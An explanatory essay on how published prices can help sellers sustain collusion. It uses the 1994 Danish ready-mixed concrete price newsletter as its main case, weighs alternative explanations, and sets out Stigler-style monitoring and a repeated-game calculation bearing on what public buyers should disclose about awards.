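# Market transparency and seller collusion: the Danish ready-mixed concrete case and what buyers should reveal about awards

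## Who learns what when a price is published

Market transparency is the ease with which buyers and sellers can find out the prices actually paid for goods. Governments have often tried to increase it by publishing prices, making firms post them or opening public purchasing records, because they expected buyers who can compare offers to push prices down. Economists who study markets with few sellers warn that sellers read published prices too, and that a group of sellers trying to keep prices high may get more use out of them than buyers do. The best-known example comes from Denmark, where the competition authority began publishing the prices of ready-mixed concrete in 1994. Prices then rose 15 to 20 percent in less than six months, according to *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005).

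### One lorry of concrete

Concrete is a simple product that a plant makes by mixing cement, gravel, sand and water to a standard strength. The plant delivers it in a lorry whose drum holds at most six cubic metres. The mix keeps for about two hours, so a plant can serve only building sites within about twenty miles. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that a Danish customer typically had fewer than five plants to choose from.

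Suppose a building contractor wants a full lorry-load of a weak grade of concrete, the kind used under a family house, and asks three plants for a price. The nearest plant has a list price, the price a seller announces to everyone before discounts, of 500 kroner a cubic metre. It offers the contractor 25 percent off, and the other two plants quote 390 and 410 kroner. The contractor accepts the nearest plant's offer and pays 375 kroner a cubic metre, or 2,250 for the load. (These prices are invented, but the discount is about the Danish average for that grade at the time.) The 375 kroner is the transaction price, which is what this buyer actually paid. The 125 kroner taken off is a secret discount, known only to the seller and the buyer who receives it. The quotes of 390 and 410 kroner are losing bids.

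Everyone in the trade can read the list price of 500 kroner. Only the contractor and the winning plant know the winning price of 375, and only the contractor knows all three offers. Each losing plant knows its own quote and that the contractor did not call back. It cannot tell whether it lost by 15 kroner or by 100, or whether the contractor postponed the job. A second contractor about to order the same load knows only the list price and whatever discount he can negotiate.

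In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to change this. It collected invoice prices from 18 plants and published three figures for each: the list price, the average transaction price, and the average of the five lowest prices in the first month of the quarter. The figures usually came out about three months late. A public buyer that bought the same load by tender and then disclosed everything would have revealed much more, as the last column shows.

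| Item | Who knows it in a private sale | Who knows it under the Danish scheme | Who knows it after a fully disclosed tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | Everyone | Everyone, plant beside plant | Everyone |
| Transaction price and discount on this load | The contractor and the winning plant | Still those two, but everyone sees the plant's average price and its five lowest averaged | Everyone |
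| Losing bids | The contractor; each losing plant knows its own | No change | Everyone |

The second contractor now has a price to bargain with, as the Council wanted. The two losing plants have also learned how far below list price their neighbour will sell.

### Why sellers watch one another

That second piece of news matters because of collusion, in which sellers together keep prices above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit when sellers agree on what to charge or who will win, which in tenders is usually called bid rigging. It is tacit when sellers have no agreement, but each keeps its price up because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets where firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and of markets where they would have to communicate. Enforcement is mostly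 aimed at the communication. The OECD secretariat points out in *Price Transparency* (2001) that firms that merely follow one another's prices break no law in most countries, even though their customers still pay the higher prices. A buyer who makes tacit collusion easier therefore can't count on a competition authority to undo the damage.

Whether collusion is explicit or tacit, each seller can gain by secretly undercutting the others. If every plant around a town charges 500 kroner, a plant that quietly offers 450 gives up a little margin and wins a lot of work. The higher the common price is above the competitive price, the more a seller gains from a secret cut. The high price therefore lasts only if the other sellers find out about cuts and respond to them. Economists use the term "monitoring" for how sellers find out whether a rival has kept to the collusive price or market share.

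Secret discounts make monitoring very hard. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe a firm that starts losing orders in an industry where such discounts are common. It can't tell from its own order book whether a rival has undercut it or demand has slumped. If it responds to a slump with a price war, it loses money for nothing, but if it ignores a real cut, it invites another. Even if the firm is sure that a rival cut prices, it may not know which one, and then it can only respond by lowering prices for everybody. According to the OECD's 2001 note, that response is more expensive and less effective than one aimed at the culprit. With plant-by-plant price figures, the firm can see whether a rival has cut prices and which one did.

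Sellers in many industries have tried telling each other their prices, but these reports are hard to trust. The Danish concrete makers' trade association told Albaek and colleagues that it received no price reports from its members. They suggest this is because a member with a motive to give secret discounts has the same motive to misreport them. A public authority that collects actual invoices avoids this problem, and so provides a check on honesty that a cartel would otherwise have to fund itself, if it could set one up at all.

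### The paradox

Two kinds of transparency are in play here. Buyer-side transparency is how well buyers can compare what different sellers charge. Seller-side transparency is how well sellers can observe one another's prices, bids and sales. Officials tend to think about one or the other depending on where they work. Consumer agencies want shoppers to be able to compare, while competition authorities worry about what passes between firms. Overgaard and Møllgaard think that both may be right, since they are often talking about different information going to different people. The trouble starts when it is the same information, and then the argument runs like this:

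1. Buyers need transaction prices in order to compare sellers.
2. Sellers who collude need transaction prices in order to catch a rival who undercuts.
3. A price published to everyone reaches both.
4. So publication can help sellers hold prices up as well as help buyers bring them down, and where the help to sellers is the larger, prices rise.

"Market transparency paradox" is a handy name for this, though it involves no contradiction. Overgaard and Møllgaard's phrase, a "two-edged sword", is probably the better description.

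Almost by definition, buyers must know prices to compare them, but how much a given group of buyers gains from publication is a question of fact. A contractor who already calls three plants before every order gains little. The theory that collusion requires some way of catching cheats is also reasonably secure, and Albaek and colleagues trace it to a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler. Whether the sellers in a particular market are colluding, or could, has to be established by investigating that market.

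It also matters whether sellers need publication to learn each other's prices. The OECD's 2001 note gives the example of two petrol stations facing each other in a town, with no others for a hundred kilometres. Each owner can see the other's sign and customers, so posting prices makes hardly any difference to what they charge. If the town had twenty stations, the owners could still drive round and read the pumps, and would have good reason to, but most motorists wouldn't bother. Posting prices would then give motorists information the sellers already had, which would probably benefit the motorists.

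When a price is published, both buyers and sellers can see it, and the effect depends partly on who reacts first. Shoppers can use price-comparison software, but so can sellers, who have more reason to run it every day. If rivals spot a price cut and match it before many shoppers have switched, the seller gains almost no business and may not cut prices next time. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe an ideal in which buyers and possible new entrants know all the prices while existing sellers don't know one another's. They call it largely a caricature, because it is hard to inform one side of a market without informing the other.

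The argument shows that publishing prices can help sellers collude, but not that it will, and there is good evidence against treating the Danish case as a general rule. Sanchez-Graells, in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, quotes a 2019 study by Duguay, Rauter and Samuels that compared government contracts above and below the value at which European Union rules require publication. Wider public access to the data led to more bids per contract, new suppliers and lower prices. It also led to worse contract performance, particularly where the project was complex or the supplier was new.

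### Past prices and future prices

The Danish figures covered sales already made. In rough terms, Overgaard and Møllgaard say that knowing past prices helps sellers police an agreement, while announcing future prices helps them reach one. Sellers who would all like to charge more still have to settle on how much more, and for which products. Many answers would work, but the sellers all need to choose the same one, and discussing it directly is illegal.

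In the early 1990s the US Department of Justice challenged the way US airlines used published fares to propose price increases to each other. The airlines fed their fares into a shared database, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which sent them daily to travel agents and every other airline. A fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it. According to the government, an airline could enter a higher fare with a first ticket date some way off, wait to see whether its rivals entered the same fare, and move the date or withdraw the fare if they did not. Attaching a last ticket date only days away to an existing discount amounted to a request that everyone drop the discount. Nobody bought a seat at the proposed fares in the meantime, so the proposals cost almost nothing, which is why economists call them cheap talk. In the settlements the airlines gave up first ticket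 dates and kept last ticket dates only for advertised promotions.

Announcing prices in advance is sometimes innocent. The European Commission accused some fifty wood pulp producers of colluding, based partly on their public price announcements, but the European Court of Justice rejected the claim that the announcements proved collusion. According to the OECD's 2001 note, buyers had pressed for quarterly announcements so that they could plan, and the producers generally did not revise a price once they had announced it. Announcements are useful to customers when they bind the seller, but a price that the seller can withdraw a week later is useful mainly to rivals.

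When a buyer publishes the result of a finished purchase, it reveals a past price, and the main danger is that this helps sellers police one another. But if the buyer purchases the same thing every year, the published price can also guide future bids, because last year's winning price is an obvious starting point for this year's. Cesi and Di Natale (2019) note that disclosure may give a cartel such focal points, which are figures sellers can settle on without discussing them, as well as easier monitoring and more effective retaliation.

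### Before the bidding and after the award

Much of the argument about transparency in public purchasing goes wrong because the word covers two kinds of publicity. Before bidding, a buyer can advertise what it wants, by when, under what rules and how it will choose. After awarding the contract, it can publish the winner, the winning price, the losing bids, the scores and the quantities. Procurement rules commonly require some of both. *Transparency in public procurement is necessary, but not for all to see*, on the University of Bristol Law School Blog, objects to rules under which buyers advertise contracts in advance and later disclose the main terms of the award, including the price.

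Advertising a tender mostly brings in bidders. A firm can't compete for a contract it never hears about, and an outside bidder is the biggest threat to a ring of local suppliers. Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017) argues for publicizing calls for tenders, so the savings it describes are not a reason to publish losing bids.

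The argument for publishing award information is different: it helps expose corruption. If an official can be bribed, a rule that opens all the bids to inspection lets a cheated bidder see that a worse offer won. The OECD's 2001 note accepts this but adds that the same rule makes it easier for bid-riggers to detect cheating on their arrangement. Suppose four firms take turns to win, and the other three submit deliberately high bids each time. The winner's name shows whether the firm whose turn it was won, and the losing bids show whether the others bid as high as they had promised. Where nothing compels disclosure, the note suggests that it might be wise not to publish bids, or to wait until long after the award. Sometimes the buyer has no choice, because a trade agreement requires openness or because the public trusts officials too little to accept secrecy.

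Twenty-five years later, the OECD secretariat still describes the same trade-off in *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). It says that clear procedures and equal access to tender information widen participation, but that early and detailed release of bids, bidders' identities and outcomes can help firms monitor each other.

Some information can help sellers collude even when it is released before the award, above all the list of bidders, because a firm that knows its rivals for a contract can contact them to fix the bids. The OECD (2025) checklist for tender design advises buyers not to reveal bidders' identities to each other. Pachnou (2026), in OECD slides, would withhold them "before, during or after the tender", which is hard to reconcile with any rule that names the winner. It is less clear whether buyers should publish their own estimate of what the job should cost.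 Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Transparency Makes Corruption Worse* (2014) argues that any information about a tender can assist collusion in a highly concentrated industry, but that in a fragmented one even the cost estimate, released in advance, can make bidding more competitive.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the purchase is made, and who decides what to disclose. This takes more than a yes-or-no decision about transparency, because the principal has to choose which items to release, to whom, when and in what detail. The Danish Council made all of these choices for concrete, perhaps without thinking of them as separate. It published list prices, averages and low prices for each plant, about three months late, in a newsletter anyone could read.

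The authority could have made any of these choices differently. If it had published a regional average without naming plants, the second contractor would still have learned that hardly anyone pays 500 kroner. He would not have learned which plant to call, and the other plants would not have learned which of their neighbours was cutting prices. But the average might not have hidden much, because only four firms were selling around Aarhus, Denmark's second city. A firm that knew its own prices and saw a low average would have had at most three others to suspect.

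## What happened when Denmark published concrete prices

Denmark had 115 ready-mixed concrete plants at the time, each competing only with the few others within lorry range of its customers. Two companies, Unicon and 4K, ran plants all over the country, and independent local firms ran the rest. According to Albaek and colleagues, whose 1997 article is the main account of the case, Unicon had 37 percent of national sales in 1987 and 4K had 11 percent. In 1989 Unicon had 43 percent, mostly because it had bought the third-largest firm. Local markets were more concentrated than these national shares suggest. Within 20 kilometres of a plant, the largest firm had on average about 70 percent of the market, and many areas of that size had a single seller.

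Concrete of a given grade is the same whoever mixes it, so sellers compete mainly on price and distance. Danish firms seldom changed their list prices and competed through discounts negotiated privately with each customer. Unicon's and 4K's list prices were almost identical within each region and usually the highest there, but these two firms also gave the largest discounts. A builder who chose a plant by its list price could easily have overpaid. In the Council's samples, discounts averaged 25 to 26 percent of the list price for the weaker of two common grades and 27 to 31 percent for the stronger. The largest discount, in the Aarhus region, was 38 percent.

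### A law built on transparency

The Council acted under the Competition Act of 1990, which aimed to promote competition partly through "the largest possible transparency of competitive conditions". The Act did not prohibit price-fixing agreements outright, so the Council had to judge each case on its merits before it could declare an agreement void or order firms to stop.

The government preferred publishing information, which was a lighter tool. In the explanatory notes to its January 1989 bill (Folketingstidende, *Forslag til Konkurrencelov*, 1989), the ministry called transparency the most important means to the Act's goals and predicted that the authority would need to intervene less as markets became more transparent. The bill also abolished the old monopoly authority, and the ministry expected the new Council to manage with about fifty full-time staff.

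The ministry defined transparency as the easiest and cheapest possible access to information about prices and terms, for producers and dealers as well as consumers. Sellers who read one another's concrete prices in the Council's newsletter were therefore using the law as its drafters intended. Albaek and colleagues note that the 1986 government report behind the law had a long chapter on the benefits of transparency but did not mention any harm from letting sellers observe each other.

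Section 9 of the bill allowed the Council to publish prices and discounts but did not require it to. Another section let it keep information confidential in special circumstances if a firm would suffer serious economic harm. The ministry's notes mention, as one possible ground for confidentiality, information that would let a firm meet competition by some means other than performance and efficiency. A colluding seller uses a rival's discounts in much this way. The committee that examined the bill, whose report is also in Folketingstidende, proposed wording to make clear that the Council need not publish the results of an investigation if doing so would not serve the Act's aims. The drafters had noticed that publication could backfire, though nobody seems to have had colluding sellers in mind.

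### Why it took an authority

The concrete makers could not have relied on their trade association for the same information, because members who gave secret discounts would have misreported their prices. If the firms had an understanding to charge 400 kroner and several secretly sold at 350, all of them would still report 400, and the association's table would show no cheating. Albaek and colleagues add that the Council would probably have disapproved of an industry exchanging its prices.

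A public authority can legally require firms to report truthfully. Under the 1989 bill, the Council could order a firm to report its prices, margins and discounts regularly for up to two years at a time. It could impose daily or weekly fines on a firm that failed to report, and a firm could be punished for giving false information deliberately or through gross negligence. With a court order, the Council's staff could also enter a firm's premises and copy its accounts.

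Overgaard and Møllgaard remark that sellers might find it ideal for a government agency, which can prosecute false reports, to require publication of actual prices and quantities. The Danish scheme published prices but not quantities, so a producer could see that a nearby competitor was discounting but had to guess how much business the discounts had won.

Compulsory reporting solves the problem of misreporting for whoever receives the figures. The trouble came from publishing reliable figures for each plant in a newsletter. If the authority had kept them to itself, it could have looked for signs of collusion without showing sellers each other's prices.

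### What the Council published

Of the 18 plants in the scheme, seven were in and around Copenhagen, six in the Aarhus region and five in Northern Jutland. The Council tracked two grades of concrete, named by their strength in megapascals (MPa). The weaker 10 MPa grade is used under family houses, and the 25 MPa grade is used for staircases and similar work.

Builders and sellers first saw these figures on 8 April 1994, when the Council released the prices for January. The April prices followed on 5 July. The Council meant to publish roughly once a quarter and published seven rounds, covering four months of 1994 and three of 1995. The last, in April 1996, gave prices for the previous November. After that the Council kept collecting figures from Unicon and 4K without releasing them, and it formally ended the scheme in December 1996.

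### Prices after publication

The average price of the two grades, weighted by the turnover of the plants in the sample, rose by 19 percent between January and October 1994. Over the same months, consumer prices rose by 1.9 percent, wholesale prices by 1.6 percent and the prices of imported raw materials by 1.1 percent. An index of home-building costs hardly moved. After October, concrete prices roughly levelled off.

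The reported 15 to 20 percent rise in Danish concrete prices mostly reflects increases in the Aarhus region, whose six plants carried about 70 percent of the weight in the index. Prices in the other two regions rose much less. For example, if prices had risen 23 percent in Aarhus and 10 percent elsewhere, an index with these weights would have risen 19 percent.

Albaek and colleagues therefore looked closely at four plants there. Unicon and 4K each had one inside the city, about two kilometres apart. The other two, Haarup and Østjysk, were in towns 25 and 40 kilometres away and had a common owner. From January to April 1994, the four plants' lowest prices for 10 MPa concrete stayed roughly constant, while their average prices rose slightly. Between April and July, prices rose by 20 to 25 percent and then stayed at the higher level.

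The differences between plants also shrank. In the early rounds a plant's price could be as much as 30 percent away from the mean of the four, but by the last rounds it was within about 2 to 4 percent. With a mean of 400 kroner, the largest gap would have fallen from 120 kroner to between 8 and 16. At each plant the average of the five lowest prices rose towards the overall average, so the deepest discounts had gone. A contractor who rang round the Aarhus plants in late 1995 would have gained very little, even though he now had much better information about what each plant charged.

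The timing of the jump fits publication as its cause fairly well. Sellers had no published figures before 8 April, and some April deliveries were probably under contracts signed earlier, so the January figures could have only partly affected April prices. By July, sellers had seen the January figures for three months and had just received April's. But the Council collected prices only once a quarter, so the jump could have come any time between April and July, and anything else that happened in those months would fit the timing just as well.

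### Why Aarhus moved more than Copenhagen

If publication raised prices by letting sellers watch each other, it should have mattered most where the newsletter covered nearly all the sellers and those sellers competed with each other. Around Aarhus, the plants in the sample supplied almost the whole market. In Copenhagen, the Council sampled only half of the region's plants, so a seller who lost an order there could still suspect several firms that weren't in the newsletter of taking it.

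Northern Jutland is thinly populated, and none of the plants sampled there were close to each other. Albaek and colleagues think they may have been local monopolies, which would explain why their discounts were initially smaller. A monopolist has no rival to watch, so its prices should hardly respond to publication.

This regional pattern is good evidence, because a general rise in costs or demand would presumably have affected Copenhagen too. It would be better evidence if the economists had predicted it before seeing the prices. They explained it afterwards, and with only three regions one can usually find an explanation for each region's prices.

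### Other things that could have raised prices

The most obvious alternative explanation is that builders were buying more concrete. A deep recession in Danish construction reached its low point in the summer of 1993. Employment in the industry rose 17.6 percent between February and November 1994, or 4.4 percent after seasonal adjustment. Concrete production was almost 20 percent higher in 1994 than in 1993.

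Higher demand pushes up prices most readily when sellers are running out of capacity, and these sellers had plenty to spare. Production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when the industry produced over 50 percent more than in 1994, it used about 41 percent of its plant capacity and 62 percent of its lorry capacity. With the same plants and lorries, the 1994 output would have used roughly 27 percent of plant capacity and 41 percent of lorry capacity. Albaek and colleagues had heard of no significant cuts in plant capacity since 1987, and firms short of lorries could import some or borrow them from a quieter region.

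Costs don't explain the rise either. Wages and energy prices barely moved from 1993 to 1994, and the price of cement, the most important ingredient, fell. Denmark's only cement maker, which also owned Unicon, faced weak competition from imports, so it would probably have raised its price too if a boom had lifted concrete prices by a fifth.

A boom in Aarhus alone remains possible. In *Supplementary Materials*, a data annex to their article, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) compare figures for Aarhus county with those for the whole country. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

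| Change | All Denmark | County of Aarhus |
|---|---|---|
| Building area started, first to second quarter of 1994 | +75% | +23% |
| Building area started, 1993 to 1994 | +18% | +4% |
| Building area started, 1994 to 1995 | +11% | +40% |
| Unemployed construction workers, first to second quarter of 1994 | −28% | −30% |
| Unemployed construction workers, 1993 to 1994 | −37% | −41% |

Unemployment among builders fell slightly faster in Aarhus than elsewhere, which gives the local-boom explanation a little support. But the area of new building started, which should track the use of foundation concrete more closely, is strong evidence against it. On this measure, Aarhus lagged well behind the country just when its concrete prices jumped. Local building boomed a year later, in 1995, when concrete prices had already levelled off.

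The grades whose prices the Council did not publish provide an approximate comparison group. In the abstract of their working paper, published ten months before the article, Albaek and colleagues report that prices of various unpublished grades moved in line with the general price level. The same firms made those grades with the same cement and delivered them in the same lorries, so higher costs or a capacity shortage should have raised their prices too. The article shows the average value per cubic metre of all concrete from plants with more than five employees, which also lagged far behind the published prices. This measure is cruder because it includes the two published grades and falls whenever customers switch to cheaper grades.

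The abstract contains no sign that the unpublished grades became cheaper. They should have done so if sellers, knowing which two grades the Council was watching, had moved their discounts onto other products. The newsletter would then have overstated how much more customers were paying.

A price war is harder to rule out. Sellers short of work in the recession may have been giving unusually deep discounts in January 1994 and may have stopped when orders returned, regardless of the newsletter. Spare capacity is consistent with this explanation, since firms with idle plants are the most tempted to start price wars. The steady prices of the unpublished grades are evidence against it, because a price war would probably spread to everything a plant sells. Settling the question would require concrete prices from 1992 and 1993.

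### The missing data

The Council had some prices from before January 1994 but refused to let Albaek and colleagues see them, saying it had not collected them for publication. The economists therefore can't say whether prices were already rising before the first newsletter, or whether the first published prices were unusually low.

They also had no prices from regions where the Council published nothing, and did not know whether any existed. A study designed today would centre on comparing price changes in regions with and without publication. They had no cost or capacity data for individual firms either, so they could not work out how much each seller could gain by undercutting the others. The whole analysis is based on seven readings from 18 plants, and the detailed argument on seven readings from four. They concede that a larger or better data set would have made their case more convincing.

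The unreleased figures for Unicon and 4K after November 1995 might have provided another test. If publication was keeping prices up, discounts should have begun to gradually return once it stopped, unless the sellers were by then used to charging the same price.

Prices alone also can't show how the sellers coordinated. The pattern in Aarhus would fit each firm giving up its discounts after seeing that they were now visible, but the firms could also have talked. A seller may even have dropped its deepest discounts only because other customers would read about them and ask for the same. The 1997 article is suitably careful, saying that publication "allowed firms to reduce the intensity of oligopoly price competition".

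The regional pattern, the unpublished grades and the failure of the cost and capacity explanations make publication the most likely cause of most of the price rise in Aarhus. The size of the effect is much less certain, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the newsletter.

### The end of the scheme and a new Act

When the Council stopped publishing prices in 1996, it explained that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together since January 1994, as it had wanted, but only because actual prices had risen. A smaller gap had seemed a sensible measure of success, but nobody had specified which price should move.

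Parliament passed a new Competition Act on 30 May 1997. Its purpose clause, in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Konkurrencelov* (1997), is to promote the efficient use of society's resources through effective competition, and does not mention transparency. The new Act also prohibited agreements that restrict competition, as European Union law already did. There is little evidence that the published concrete prices led Parliament to replace the 1990 law. OECD (2000), a review of Danish competition policy, calls that law "ineffective" and reports that many people credit a 1993 OECD survey of the Danish economy, published before the first concrete newsletter, with starting the debate that led to reform.

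### How later accounts differ

Published accounts differ on how quickly prices rose. The 1997 article reported a rise of 15 to 20 percent within a year. Eight years later, two of its three writers, Overgaard and Møllgaard, wrote that the same rise took less than six months from the first publication. The accounts can both be right if the six months are counted from April 1994, when the newsletter first appeared, and the year from January, the month of the first prices. The safest figure to quote is 19 percent from January to October, because it comes with dates.

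The later account also lists only four firms around Aarhus, all with published prices. According to the 1997 article, these were four plants, two of which (Haarup and Østjysk) had the same owner, and the Council's sample left out another competitor near the city. The newsletter therefore covered three independent sellers and missed a fourth, presumably a small one. Close agreement between Haarup's and Østjysk's prices is not evidence of collusion, since one owner could set both. The stronger evidence is that Unicon and 4K, which were separately owned and two kilometres apart, raised their prices by 25 percent in tandem.

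The economists also became more confident. In 1997 they argued that a business upturn and capacity limits seemed to explain little. By 2005 they wrote that an upturn or rising costs "can be ruled out", though they presented no new data to justify the change.

The Danish competition authority, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, now accepts the 1997 article's conclusion that publishing the prices raised them. *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019), its article on price signalling, uses the case as a warning to firms and public bodies. This is a notable admission because the authority ran the scheme, but the 2019 article relies on the 1997 one and adds no evidence, even though the authority may still have the earlier prices that the economists never saw. It also presents concrete as an example of sellers learning their competitors' future prices, when the newsletter contained only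 past ones. A re-analysis by anyone outside the original team is hard to find, so after almost thirty years the case still depends on one short article and its annex.

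## Working out how much a disclosure helps sellers police an agreement

The Danish case alone can't settle how much difference a disclosure would make elsewhere. A buyer thinking of publishing its prices has to ask what sellers could find out anyway, and whether the extra information would change what they do. Economists' standard method for working this out is rough, but it implies that a few patient sellers need surprisingly little information to hold an agreement together, so a buyer who hides only some information may achieve nothing.

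### Guessing from lost orders

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing an agreement as a problem of information. Sellers have to infer a rival's secret discounts from the customers they lose. A price cut helps the cheating seller only if it wins business, and then another seller loses orders.

The gap is hard to interpret because customers also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the seller to a dice player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 could easily be bad luck, but losing 400 in 1,000 almost certainly means the die is loaded. A seller with many customers can therefore spot cheating more reliably than a seller with few.

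Stigler put numbers on this. Suppose a market has four sellers, and 80 percent of customers normally return to the same supplier. If there are only 20 customers, a cheat can take extra business from each rival worth about 19 percent of an average seller's sales before that rival has reason to suspect it. With 100 customers the figure is about 8 percent. (Stigler assumed that a rival becomes suspicious when its losses, and the cheat's share of them, are each more than one standard deviation above normal.)

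Having many customers also makes leaks more likely. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller who gives 100 discounts has a 63 percent chance that at least one is discovered. Stigler therefore expected colluding sellers to keep to the agreed price with small customers while secretly cutting prices for large ones.

Stigler thought discounts to public buyers were unusually easy to detect, because these buyers announce what they pay. He called publicly opened sealed bids, with every bidder's price and specification, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting", and predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who fully report the prices they are offered. He put construction at the other extreme, because the important buyers keep changing and a seller has few regular customers whose departure would suggest a rival's discount. Danish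 contractors did come back for more concrete, but their next building site might be nearer another plant. A lost order was therefore weak evidence of a discount, so a newsletter with plant-by-plant prices was more useful to these sellers than it would have been to most.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled the difficulty of telling a rival's cheating from a slump in demand. Each seller in the model chooses how much to produce and sees the market price but not its rivals' output. To deter cheating, the sellers have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, so a slump sometimes sets one off when nobody has cheated. Reliable figures on what each seller charged would let them avoid these wars.

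Green and Porter's model gives some support to the suspicion that Danish concrete makers were in a price war just before the newsletter appeared, because it predicts price wars during slumps like the one in Danish construction. But the prices of the unpublished grades were steady, which is evidence against a price war.

Sellers sometimes make elaborate plans to get better evidence of cheating than their own order books provide. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe a group of shipping lines with about 70 percent of the trade between Northern Europe and the United States. In the 1990s these lines proposed an independent "enforcement authority" that could read all of a member's documents, interview its staff and fine it up to $150,000 for breaking the pricing agreements. The European Commission prohibited the arrangement in 1998.

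### What a cheat gains and loses

Overgaard and Møllgaard set out the usual calculation for deciding whether an agreement can hold. A few identical sellers set prices each period, which is a quarter in what follows but could be a day or a year. Each seller charges the collusive price as long as everyone else has done so. If the sellers discover that one of them has cut its price, they all go back to competing permanently.

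A seller compares three possible profits for a quarter. It earns the collusive profit if everyone keeps to the high price, the deviation profit if it alone undercuts, and the competitive profit once the agreement has collapsed. Two differences between them matter:

- Temptation, T = deviation profit − collusive profit. This is what the cheat gains in a quarter of undetected cheating.
- Deterrence, D = collusive profit − competitive profit. This is what it loses in every quarter after the agreement collapses.

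The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller gives to next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. At δ = 0.97, a promise of 100 kroner next quarter is worth 97 kroner now. If rivals discover every cut by the end of the quarter, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The cheat gains T this quarter.
2. From next quarter it loses D every quarter. In today's money the loss is δD + δ²D + δ³D and so on, which adds up to δD/(1 − δ).
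3. Cheating doesn't pay if T is no larger than δD/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives **δ ≥ T/(T + D)**.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the least weight sellers must give to next period's profit for collusion to hold. A lower value means collusion is easier.

Now suppose that rivals discover a price cut only with probability i, and that a seller who cheats undetected returns to the collusive price. The gain is still T, but the expected loss is i times what it was. The same rearrangement gives **δ ≥ T/(T + iD)**, so sellers have to be more patient when detection is less likely.

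Alternatively, rivals may always discover a cut, but only after a lag of s extra quarters. The cheat then collects T for s + 1 quarters before the losses begin. Its gains are T(1 − δ^(s+1))/(1 − δ), and its losses are δ^(s+1)D/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if δ^(s+1) ≥ T/(T + D), so the critical discount factor is **the (s + 1)th root of T/(T + D)**. Since T/(T + D) is less than one, a longer lag raises the critical discount factor toward one and makes collusion harder.

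### Four sellers and a cheat

Suppose four equal sellers together earn 100 a quarter at the collusive price, or 25 each. They sell the same product, so a seller who slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost 100. If the agreement collapses, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. T is therefore 100 − 25 = 75, D is 25 − 0 = 25, and the critical discount factor is 75/100 = 0.75 with immediate detection. It rises to 0.866 with a lag of one quarter and 0.931 with a lag of three.

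These thresholds look demanding until one asks how patient firms are. A discount factor of 0.97 a quarter corresponds to an interest rate of about 13 percent a year, which is quite high for an established company. At that rate the four sellers can sustain collusion if they have only a 9 percent chance per quarter of discovering a cut. The same assumptions give these results for other numbers of sellers:

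| Sellers | Critical discount factor, immediate detection | Lag of one quarter | Lag of three quarters | Lowest detection probability that sustains collusion at 0.97 | Longest lag that does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.841 | 3% | 21 quarters |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.866 | 0.931 | 9% | 8 quarters |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.974 | 28% | 2 quarters |

Partial secrecy may therefore change little when there are few sellers. If a buyer reduces four sellers' chance of discovering a price cut from certainty to 20 percent, they still have more than twice the 9 percent chance they need to sustain the agreement. Even without publication, gossip or a customer asking a rival to match an offer might give them that 9 percent. Secrecy also deprives other buyers of the published price. It is more useful with ten sellers, since withholding prices for three quarters is just enough to make collusion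 fail.

Buying infrequently can hinder collusion more than keeping awards secret. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that large, rare orders work much like a detection lag, because the next chance to retaliate is far off. If the same four sellers bid against each other only once every three years, for one big contract, the weight they give to the next contract is 0.97 to the twelfth power, or about 0.69. This is below the 0.75 needed to sustain collusion, so collusion fails even if the buyer publishes everything. The result holds only if the sellers don't also meet in other markets, where they could retaliate.

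If the concrete makers around Aarhus were as patient as the sellers in this example, a small chance of discovering a discount would have been enough for them to sustain a high price before the newsletter existed. Perhaps they didn't because they almost never discovered discounts, or because they were much less patient. Or perhaps they could have sustained a high price all along but had never settled on one.

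### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't cover the last possibility, because it shows when collusion can last but not whether it will start. Sellers who are patient enough can sustain almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels, so they still have to settle on one, and announcements of future prices help them do so.

US airlines made such announcements through a shared fare database. Overgaard and Møllgaard report that several rounds of proposals and counter-proposals ended with the airlines raising their cheapest fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes. The increase was worth an estimated $7 million a month to one airline. The database also shortened the time it took to detect an airline that departed from the higher fares.

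A seller can even announce the whole strategy in public. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Valassis, one of two leading American producers of newspaper inserts, did this on a call with financial analysts in 2004. According to the Commission, Valassis's chief executive said the company would bid above the market price for its rival's customers, watch how the rival responded, and restart the price war if the rival competed for Valassis's customers. These three actions correspond to the collusive price, monitoring and punishment in the repeated-game model.

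The formula also treats collusion as all or nothing. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that sellers too impatient to hold the monopoly price may still be able to hold a lower one. This makes no difference in the four-seller example, because a lower price shrinks T and D in the same proportion. But where products differ and a cheat can win only some of its rivals' customers, a modest price increase is easier to sustain than a large one. There, a disclosure could raise prices somewhat even if it doesn't make full collusion possible.

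Other simplifications bear on how far to trust the numbers:

- Rivals may miss a cut, but they never mistake a slump for one. Adding false alarms, as Green and Porter did, makes good information more valuable to sellers.
- All the sellers are equally patient. If they aren't, the least patient one decides whether the agreement holds.
- No new firm enters the market. High published prices may attract one.
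- Sellers punish forever, although a long price war hurts them too and they might prefer to forgive.

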